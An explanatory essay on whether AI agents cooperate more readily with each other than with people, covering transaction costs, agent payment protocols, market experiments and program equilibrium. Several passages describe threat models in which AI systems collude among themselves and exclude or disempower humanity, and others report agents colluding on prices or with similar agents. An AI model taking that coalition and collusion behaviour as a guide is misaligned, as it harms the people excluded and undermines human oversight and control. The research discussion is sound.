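# AI agents cooperating more readily with each other than with humans

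## The claim and the argument behind it

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can act on the world, for instance by buying, selling or sending messages. Some researchers expect such agents to cooperate more readily with each other than with people, because they can share protocols, act at machine speed and perhaps inspect one another. Some go further and infer that in a world with many powerful AIs, people would become outsiders to an economy the AIs run among themselves, and that humanity could lose control this way. How agents will interact with people and with each other is an open question in economics, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025).

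A small manufacturer that needs a Polish version of a product manual might leave the purchase to an AI agent. The agent finds two offers of the same quality, one for 300 euros from a translation agency's AI agent and one for 290 euros from a freelance translator who answers her own email. The buyer's agent can settle scope, price and deadline with the agency's agent in seconds. To deal with the translator, it has to write to her, wait for her to read the message, answer her questions about the wording, and perhaps wait again overnight. If the delay and extra messages cost the manufacturer 25 euros, and dealing with the agency's agent costs 1 euro, the translator's offer comes to 315 euros and the agency's to 301. The translator loses the job although she charges less. This can happen even if neither agent prefers machines, and it leaves the manufacturer 14 euros better off.

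### The terms

The manufacturer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "principal" and "agent" in much the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, though they concede that the line between an AI agent and a mere AI system is not always clear.

The 25 euros are a transaction cost, the cost of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the agreement. Since Ronald Coase's work of 1937, economists have used transaction costs to explain why some activity takes place inside firms and some on markets. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues break these costs down into learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They think AI agents could do all four at very low marginal cost.

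Once the two agents close their deal, the translator is an outsider, someone who is affected by a deal but had no part in making it. That alone does not wrong the translator, since sellers routinely lose customers to other sellers. Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others whom the rules were meant to protect. If the agents of three agencies had agreed never to ask less than 300 euros, they would have colluded against the manufacturer, because competition law exists to protect buyers from such agreements.

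Cooperation is easily confused with coordination, which means choosing actions that fit together when the parties have little or no conflict of interest. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and neither cares which. One signal is enough, because neither gains by signalling left and going right. Cooperation means acting so that all the parties do better than if each pursued only its own immediate gain, and usually at least one of them has a reason to cheat. For example, a manufacturer that has received a translation can refuse to pay for it, and telling the translator beforehand that it will pay does not remove that temptation.

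### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study the temptation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in a well-known computer tournament, according to *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* in the Axelrod documentation. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

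| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any game has the same structure if a player gets the most from defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

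Ordinary trade can also be a prisoner's dilemma. In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap gives each of them 3, and if neither hands over a cap, each is left with 1. Someone who keeps their cap and receives the other has 4, while someone who gives theirs away and receives nothing has 0. Every market therefore needs a way around the dilemma, and the claim that AI agents cooperate better with each other is partly a claim that they have a better way around it than people do.

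*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind and Oxford, points out that both players already know everything relevant about the game, so further understanding or communication would not change which choice is better for each of them. A conditional commitment would change it. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, B no longer has the option of defecting alone. B then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional promise from A fails because B would defect and get 5.

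### Three meanings of "more readily"

The claim that AI agents cooperate more readily with each other than with people could mean that an agent cooperates more often when its partner is another agent than when its partner is a person, for example in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It could also mean that agents need less time, money and effort to reach a deal with each other than with people, or that they can make kinds of agreement with each other that people cannot make at all. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

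Agents that agree more readily may not cooperate more. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), people and language-model agents played a game of conquest in which players could negotiate support. The agents tended to accept proposals outright, while people tended to make counteroffers or walk away. The agents kept their agreements 70.2% of the time and people 65.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better at 77.7%. People won significantly more often than the reference agents, despite being less agreeable. The study compares kinds of player, so it does not show whether an agent treats another agent differently from a person. *CooperBench* (2026) found similar limits to cooperation in joint work, where agents that shared a programming workload did much worse than a single agent given all of it, even though nothing technical prevented them from talking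 to each other.

AI agents could also cooperate more with each other than with humans without any saving in cost or special access. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent might reason when it meets a close copy of itself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma: the copy will probably choose as I do, so I can expect a payoff of 3 if I cooperate and 1 if I defect. The copies need not exchange messages or sign anything. Decision theorists dispute whether such reasoning is sound, but an agent that follows it will cooperate with its copies and have no such reason to cooperate with a stranger, human or machine.

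Access to each other's code does not guarantee that two agents will cooperate more often, because each might discover that the other intends to defect.

### Machines among themselves

Before language-model agents existed in their present form, Dafoe and colleagues described how cooperation between machines might differ from cooperation that includes people. They expected machines to exchange far more information per second, to respond more closely to each other's strategies, and to follow the principles of rational choice more closely. Servers in a data centre, using fixed protocols, already communicated at far higher bandwidth than human language allows. They added that machines that learn to communicate with each other tend to develop codes that people find hard to interpret, and that machines may cooperate well only with partners whose strategies they are used to. All-machine groups might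 therefore reach solutions, good and bad, that no human group has reached.

When the group includes people, other factors matter, including habits of thought, culture, expectations, and movements that others can read. Their example is self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but had trouble with assertive human drivers, even when a driver only inched forward at a junction. They considered common ground between humans and machines, the shared background that gives a message its meaning, to be perhaps the greatest challenge in communication. This part of the agenda is dated, because agents built on language models negotiate in ordinary English, which gives them common ground with people that the systems of 2020 lacked, though the differences in speed and bandwidth remain.

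AI agents do not always get along with each other. A report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. They failed more because their conventions clashed than because they lacked skill, and two human drivers taught these conflicting rules might have done no better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that two machines automatically share a protocol.

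The report defines conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. One example in the report is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant does this, nobody can get a table.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others. German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, which raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid undercutting each other. The authors expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, but they do not expect the same of conflict and collusion. Those problems come from the agents' goals, so more capable agents may do more harm.

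The translator's case fits none of the three very well. The two agents coordinated, reached a deal that suited both principals and broke no rule. It is closer to what Dafoe and colleagues call exclusion, where people who are better at cooperating can harm those outside their circle merely by cooperating. They nevertheless hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit society overall. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, that gains in the ability to threaten or coerce tend to cancel out when everybody has them, and that history seems to have favoured larger circles of cooperation over smaller ones. The hypothesis is least reassuring when the gains are not widely shared, and the worry about AI agents is that the gains might go mostly to pairs of machines.

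### The argument in six premises

Writers rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Shared protocols and machine speed make dealing among AI agents cheaper than dealing between an AI agent and a person.
2. Legibility, or how far one party can tell before acting what another will do and why, lets AI agents make commitments that people cannot join.
3. AI agents favour AI partners, and people treat AI partners worse than they treat human ones.
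4. AI agents do in fact cooperate with each other.
5. Cheaper dealing among AI agents leaves people out.
6. Being left out disempowers people, meaning that they lose for good their ability to influence the economy, the state and their own future.

Premises 1 to 4 concern whether AI agents deal more easily with each other than with humans. Someone could accept all four and still reject premise 5, or accept premise 5 and think that people left out of these dealings keep their power through ownership, votes and law.

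Premise 1 is that AI agents lower dealing costs more between two agents than between an agent and a person. Much of what economists have written supports only the claim that agents lower these costs in general, as Shahidi and colleagues argue. An agent that drafts messages, waits patiently and checks deliveries for almost nothing also makes it cheaper to buy from a human translator. The translator can also hire an agent of her own. Dafoe and colleagues foresaw this arrangement, in which two people each have an AI representative and the two AIs take over the work of cooperating. The AIs then do all the dealing, but the two people are still the principals in the deal.

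The technical idea behind premise 2 is program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. People cannot submit a readable copy of their intentions, but they can bind themselves in other ways, and Dafoe and colleagues list several, including contracts, reputation and handing the decision to a trusted third party. The premise therefore holds only if AIs can use their new method of commitment to secure agreements that none of these older methods could. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described many of the results on commitment and mutual transparency among AIs as still very much theoretical.

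Premise 3 joins two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is AI-AI bias, a tendency of AI systems to choose options presented by AI over equivalent options presented by people. The second is the machine penalty, the fall in cooperation or generosity when people believe that their partner is a machine. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), calls the machine penalty a recurrent finding but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) provides one counterexample to the penalty. In its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, people who could exchange messages with their partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another person. If that pattern were general, the second claim would be false wherever people can talk to the machine.

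Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks. The failures of joint work in *CooperBench* are evidence against it. *CooperBench* also suggests that agents may need the same abilities to work with each other as to work with people. If so, the two kinds of cooperation would improve together, and better teamwork among agents would not by itself open a gap between them. In support of the premise, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) cites recent security incidents in which OpenAI models showed a strong tendency to cooperate with similar agents on a task. The paper leaves open why agents might do this. They may value other agents only as a means, in which case similarity matters because it makes shared goals and easy coordination more likely. Or they may come to care about other agents for their own sake. If the first explanation is right, agents would also cooperate with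 a sufficiently useful human, which they might not do if the second is right.

Whether premises 5 and 6 hold depends on who counts as "people". In the opening example, the translator is left out but the manufacturer is not. Premise 5 holds for people in general only if sellers like the translator can offer nothing that makes up for the extra cost of dealing with them. In the example, that cost is 24 euros, which the translator could offset with a lower price or better work. Premise 6 holds only if people like the manufacturer also lose control.

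### A weak and a strong version

The weak version of the argument concludes that people who deal in person suffer an economic disadvantage: they get fewer deals, later or on worse terms. This needs premise 5 and either premise 1 or the first half of premise 3, since an agent's bias towards machine sellers would lose the translator the job just as surely as a delay would. It also needs a modest form of premise 4, that agents complete ordinary transactions with each other. It doesn't need special commitments or premise 6, and every agent may be perfectly loyal to its principal. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most agents to be loyal in this way, acting as human proxies whose cooperation and rivalry reflect the interests of the people behind them. If they are right, people without an agent, or with a poor one, will lose out to other people.

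In the strong version, AIs form a coalition that excludes humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, briefly describes twenty superintelligences with different goals that cooperate with each other and not with humans. This version depends heavily on premise 2, because AIs whose goals conflict need some way to trust each other that people cannot use. Premise 4 has to hold for the highest stakes as well as for translations, and premises 5 and 6 have to hold for nearly everyone. Low dealing costs would help such a coalition form but are not necessary, and how people treat AI partners hardly matters. The AIs must also have stopped pursuing their principals' goals and be pursuing their own, which none of the six premises covers.

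Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), tried to fill this gap with an argument from evolutionary biology. Developers copy and extend the AI systems that do well and drop the others, and Hendrycks argues that this is enough for natural selection to act on AIs and favour selfish ones. The mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would then produce it among AIs but exclude humans. Reciprocity, helping those who can be expected to return the help, makes sense only while humans have something to offer, and once AIs are far more capable, people would end up "left out in the cold". Kin selection favours helping relatives when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. This would favour AIs helping each other, because they are much more closely related to each other than to us. Where groups compete, a group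 of AIs and humans would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans contributed something. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that consulting humans would only slow AIs down, so they would have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas.

The evolutionary argument can also support the opposite prediction, that AIs will fight each other instead of forming a coalition. In the same paper, Hendrycks warns that selection makes altruism hard to sustain and could fill the world with AIs "locked in perpetual conflict". Kin selection would lead copies of one model to cooperate, but the strong version of the claim requires cooperation across models with different makers and different goals, where relatedness helps less. Reciprocity could sustain that cooperation, at least as long as each AI has something useful to the others.

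Yang and Zhai also consider AIs with survival-driven goals, which would hold their own resources and compete with humans much as another species would. They think such AIs are unlikely to become common because they would be dangerous and of little economic use. That is a good reason to expect that few people would ask for one, but it is less reassuring about goals that arise in training or through competition without anyone asking for them, which is the case Hendrycks has in mind.

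## Shared protocols and machine speed

Premise 1 holds only if AI agents save more by dealing with each other than by dealing with people. This is easier to test if we split transaction costs into search, negotiation, payment, checking and enforcement. Protocols, which are fixed message formats that software on both sides can read, reduce some of these costs a lot and others very little.

### One purchase, from discovery to settlement

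Suppose the manufacturer's agent buys its Polish manual from the translation agency's agent, and both follow the standards of late 2026. The buyer's agent first fetches the English manual from the company's files using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI agents with databases, files and other software. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains the gain by counting connections. Without a common standard, ten agents and twenty tools might need 200 connectors, one for each pair. With a standard, each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of 30. In the version released in July 2026, every request includes the agent's identity and abilities, so any server can answer it without a record of earlier exchanges. Developers download the software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model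 Context Protocol's own announcement (2026). The agent would fetch the manual in the same way for a human translator, so MCP makes both kinds of deal cheaper.

To find sellers, the buyer's agent can use Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents that Google launched in April 2025. The agency publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its website, listing what its agent can do, how to connect and how to log in. The buyer's agent reads the card and picks the first connection method that it also supports (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Before A2A, companies had to write new code for each pair of agents that were to work together. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) presents avoiding this work as the main saving. The foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A, and says more than 150 organisations support A2A. The buyer's agent still has to know which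 websites to check, and the card is the seller's own description of itself. Sellers can sign their cards, but a signature proves only who issued the card, not how good the agency's Polish is.

The buyer's agent then sends a request, and the agency's agent opens a numbered task. The task passes through fixed states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and it stops at "input required" when the agency's agent has a question. Neither side has to guess whether the other has read a message. The agents still have to agree on a price in the text of their messages, as two people would by email, because the standard doesn't help with that.

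Online shops have a similar standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google presented in January 2026. In UCP, "negotiation" means finding the features that the shop and the agent both support, such as discounts or delivery options, and involves no haggling. Each publishes a list of its supported features, and Shopify's *Agent profiles and UCP negotiation* explains how Shopify works out what the two lists have in common.

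A2A also assumes that agents can't see each other's model, memory, tools or plans. If agents can make special commitments by reading each other's code, they will need something other than A2A to do so.

For payment, the two agents can use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agency sends a signed description of the order and its price. The buyer's agent replies with two signed permissions, called mandates. One shows the agency that the agent may buy this order, and the other shows the payment companies that it may pay for it. The purchasing manager can approve the final order on screen, or she can sign limits beforehand, such as up to 320 euros for delivery by Friday, and let the agent sign the final order. The screen where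 she signs must run on software with no language model in it, because the designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. The agency and the payment processor both return signed receipts.

Very small payments need a different arrangement because a fixed card fee would exceed the payment. For example, the agency's agent might look up technical terms in a dictionary that charges a tenth of a cent per look-up. Under x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the dictionary's server responds to the request with its price and 402, an old web status code meaning "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and sends the request again. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the server returns the entry. The agent does this without an account or human approval.

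Web engineers reserved the 402 "Payment Required" code in the 1990s, but it had little effect because there was no agreed format for the payment. Cloudflare reported in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that sites on its network sent bots more than a billion 402 replies a day, often to no effect. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a separate foundation had taken over the x402 protocol. That foundation's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, and the protocol now supports cards as well as stablecoins.

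The manufacturer still has to check whether the translation is correct, since none of these standards covers that. A draft standard called ERC-8004 would help a little by keeping public records of customer feedback on agents and independent checks of their work.

Enforcement is harder still. AP2's receipts provide useful evidence of who authorised what, but its designers left disputes to others. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, it is unclear whether the buyer, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the seller should pay if an agent buys the wrong thing. The rules for reversing card payments are also designed for purchases at human speed. In this respect, an agent may be safer dealing with a human seller, because then only one side of the deal raises new legal questions.

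Most of these savings do not require an AI seller. AP2 allows for merchants that run ordinary software, so a freelance translator who sells fixed packages through an online shop could take an agent's order and payment without having an agent herself. But she can't match the speed of the agency's agent, which answers the buyer's agent's questions and counteroffers in seconds. Under present standards, the extra saving between two agents comes mostly from these exchanges, so premise 1 depends more on speed than on shared formats.

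### No rule for scarce goods

Speed matters more when several buyers want the same thing. Suppose ten agents ask for the agency's only free slot this week. The protocols let all ten reach the agency, identify themselves and pay, but include no rule for choosing among the agents. Aldridge calls allocation the missing layer of agent commerce. She compares what MCP, x402 and ERC-8004 provide with what a market needs, and finds no standard for deciding who gets a resource that many agents want.

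In her own remedy, each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as price or battery life, and the method matches buyers to products on that basis. Reporting a handful of such weights is far easier than reporting a full ranking of hundreds of products. In 100 simulated markets, 15.6% of agents ended up worse off than they could expect from a lottery, compared with 50.3% under random assignment. If three buyers rank three products in the same order, no assignment can leave all three better off than a lottery would, because one of them has to take the worst product. Agents can also gain by misreporting what their users want.

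Aldridge was proposing a solution, which may have biased her view of the problem. Sellers can manage without a common standard: the agency can raise its price, hold an auction or keep a waiting list. But if it does none of these, it will probably serve whoever asks first, and a person competing with ten agents will rarely be first. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should make such rules explicit before they study how agents behave in markets. Otherwise, the ability to act in parallel could become a strategic advantage without improving the market.

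### Speed on the stock exchange

Stock exchanges show how much a speed advantage can matter. Many process each order as it arrives and, among orders at the same price, fill the earliest first. By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge's account of the research, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making (standing ready to buy and sell at quoted prices) on most exchanges.

If one such firm offers 100 shares at 10.00 euros and news makes them worth 10.05, the first trader to reach the exchange can buy at the old price and gain 5 euros, unless the firm withdraws its offer first. Aldridge cites measurements from the London Stock Exchange showing that such races were frequent, lasted microseconds and made up a substantial share of trading. Nobody can read a headline and press a key in that time, so people can't take part directly.

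The race for speed is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stays slow loses to one that invests in speed, so every firm invests. Competition then uses up the gains, and investors bear the cost through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. But the early studies Aldridge cites found that algorithmic trading as a whole narrowed that gap, so investors may have benefited overall. People have lost the role of market maker, but they still own shares and trade them through brokers and funds.

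The economist Eric Budish and his colleagues proposed to end the race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and clears them together at a single price. In the example, everyone who saw the news now bids for the 100 shares in the same auction, which pushes the price up to about 10.05. A trader who arrives a microsecond early gains nothing, so traders have to compete on price.

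The drawback of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. When the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became more liquid and their prices more efficient. However, faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. In Europe, regulators found that 99.9% of the orders in periodic auctions took their prices from other markets, so these auctions contributed little to price discovery.

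Frequent batches remove the advantage of being a microsecond faster, but people trading by hand would still be at a disadvantage. If the batches were far enough apart for someone to read the news and think about it, share prices could be out of date for minutes. A translation's value doesn't change from one second to the next, so the manufacturer's agent could collect offers until the evening and then choose the best one. Slow sellers in a market like that lose out only if buyers don't wait for them, and waiting does almost no harm unless the job is urgent.

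### Experiments with software traders

Software can also beat people in markets without microsecond races. In 2001 Rajarshi Das and colleagues at IBM let people and software agents trade in the same continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and a trade takes place when two offers meet. The researchers gave each trader private values or costs for the goods, which let them calculate each trader's gains. The agents used bidding rules that were simple by today's standards, yet they consistently earned significantly more than the people did. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier experiments all-human and all-agent markets had both come close to perfect efficiency. The agents had no private protocol and excluded nobody from trading.

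*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with language-model agents on both sides. Assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents sold for businesses, using invented data on Mexican restaurants and contractors. An agent could search, send a message, propose an order, pay, or fetch new messages. The assistants didn't know at first which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and the service agents didn't know the customers' budgets or tastes, so the agents had to find out by talking to each other.

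Leading models came close to the best possible result when search worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

A seller who answers her own email would nearly always be too late in such a market, even when the buyer would lose nothing by waiting. This supports premise 1, but the cause is a flaw in the buyers' agents rather than a real saving. The flaw also hurts the customers, so they have a reason to want it fixed, and a developer could try telling the agent to collect several offers before choosing. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may wait for more offers. The study also had no human sellers, so it shows how being slow hurts a seller but not how agents would treat a person.

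Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a field trial in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. The agents interviewed their owners for less than ten minutes, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

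The agents had no negotiation protocol and bargained in ordinary English on the office chat system. Agents can therefore make deals with each other without a special format, and a person reading the same channel could in principle have made an offer too.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, one of which determined who actually got what. Everyone had an agent, but in two of the versions each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs.

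The trial had no comparison group of employees who haggled for themselves, so it can't show how much time or money the agents saved. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered. Strangers with more at stake might have bargained harder or tried to trick each other's agents.

### How much trade runs between agents

No reliable figure exists for all commerce between AI agents. The best measurements cover x402, because it leaves public records on blockchains, and they show a much smaller market than the number of payments suggests. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026. It also traced where the money went. In about 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked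 wallets, which might be one operator paying itself or a company's internal bookkeeping.

Such payments are easy to produce in bulk because the facilitators cover the network fees. Repeating all 136.7 million would cost about $356,000 in fees. Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount they could show had reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be manufactured. There were also few sellers. An official catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

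Even independent payments may not come from AI agents, since any simple script can use x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with very few buyers left $25.6 million, of which roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like the work of agents. Hodge classifies an address that keeps paying the same price as an ordinary script, so the analysis may miss agents that repeat one job. The report that Visa commissioned counts $15.0 million up to April 2026 after removing wash trades and tests, but it does not try to separate agents from scripts.

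These figures don't separate deals between two agents from other payments, because the seller in an x402 payment may just be a server that charges for data. They also leave out purchases on ordinary card networks, which suit agents that book flights or shop for people. Trade between agents may be larger there, but nobody has published a count. There is no public evidence yet of an economy run among AI agents.

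### Who can join

The main objection to treating these protocols as a barrier is that anyone with an agent can use them. Ramesh Raskar of MIT, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, expects every person, organisation, car and fridge to have at least one agent. His example is a 70-year-old woman in rural India whose agent buys her train ticket, negotiates a hotel rate and plans meals that suit her medical condition.

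Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, thinks personal agents could strengthen consumers against companies. In notes published by Cowen (2026) in *The economics of agents*, he points out that companies profit from inattentive customers, such as those who forget to cancel a subscription, and he expects agents to make customers more rational. Collison admits that this assumes the agents are on the consumer's side. People without an agent can still write to one, since language models understand ordinary English.

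Many owners will want to approve what their agents do, however, and the agents then have to wait for a human to respond. The standards allow for this: an MCP tool can ask the user for confirmation, an A2A task can wait for input or authorisation, and AP2 lets a person approve the final order. If the manufacturer's purchasing manager has to approve the order and she is asleep, the agency's agent waits until morning, and by then the translator may have answered her email. Two agents get the full benefit of their speed only if their owners give up approving individual deals.

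Principals can keep some control by setting limits beforehand, as AP2 allows. A price limit prevents overspending but not senseless purchases. In Anthropic's trial, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. People may accept that risk for small purchases but insist on checking large ones, in which case two agents would have much less of an advantage where the most money is at stake. Competition could make buyers less cautious, because one who takes until morning to approve an order may lose the agency's last free slot to a rival's agent.

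## Reading each other's code and making binding commitments

Even when agents can make deals more easily, they may still be tempted to cheat. After the two agents have agreed on a price for the Polish manual, the agency can still deliver careless work, and the manufacturer can still refuse to pay. Premise 2 is that AI agents have a way out of this prisoner's dilemma that people lack, because one program can read another's code before it acts. Mathematicians have proved that this works for short programs, but it is still mostly a future possibility for the neural networks behind today's agents. People also have other ways to make binding commitments.

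### Programs as players

Suppose two players each submit a program that will choose for them whether to cooperate or defect. Each program receives the other's code as input, and then both act at the same time. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term and showed that two such programs can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

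The short program he used cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from the opening section, two players who both submit it get 3 each. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 1 at most. The same is true for B, so neither has a reason to switch, and they can cooperate without a court, reputations or future dealings.

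*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. According to the paper, Howard and McAfee had each described this program in the 1980s. Two such programs defect against each other if even one variable name differs, so agents that two companies wrote separately would never cooperate. The companies could agree to use the same source code or exchange lists of approved programs, but people would then have to decide beforehand which programs to trust.

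Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that any outcome can be a program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the other side did its worst, which here is 1. For example, A's program might always cooperate while B's cooperates only 40% of the time, so that A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 4.2. If each program defects whenever the other's text changes, A can't gain by changing its program, because it would then get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria, and some are very unfair.

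### Predicting the other program

A more flexible program would predict what the other will do instead of comparing texts. It could run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever. The game then needs a rule for programs that never stop, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting them as having defected.

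*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With a small probability, say one in ten, the program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten programs on average. The last one cooperates, and every program before it copies that choice. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, compared with 3 from cooperating.

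An agent can simulate another program without understanding it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation therefore works against programs that are hard to interpret. It is harder to extend to larger groups. With three players, a program that simulates each of the other two nine times out of ten starts 1.8 new simulations on average, each of those starts 1.8 more, and the number grows without limit. A coalition of many AIs would need a more elaborate method.

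### Cooperation by proof

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

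No other program can exploit DUPOC. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements, so DUPOC never gets the payoff of 0 for cooperating while the other program defects. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so DUPOC defects too and gets 1.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided that they can search through long enough proofs. This is counterintuitive because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. The proof seems to have to go on forever, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. When Critch and his co-authors asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed defection.

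The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about a particular statement. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. This condition doesn't hold automatically, because a system powerful enough to do arithmetic can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. For two DUPOC programs, the condition follows from their code, because if there is a short enough proof that both will cooperate, both will find it and cooperate.

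In outline, the argument for two DUPOC programs runs as follows.

1. Construct a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The system can then prove what S states, and it can also confirm that S has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs will cooperate.
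3. Both programs cooperate if such a proof exists. So if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so this reasoning is a proof of S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

Because S refers to itself, the argument avoids an infinite regress of programs reasoning about programs. It also works for programs with different code. In the version by Barasz and colleagues, A stands for "the first program cooperates" and B for "the second program cooperates". A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first one cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would prove both statements, so both programs would cooperate and "A and B" would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The two programs can even be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues assumed unlimited time to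 search for proofs, while Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that limits the length of the proofs.

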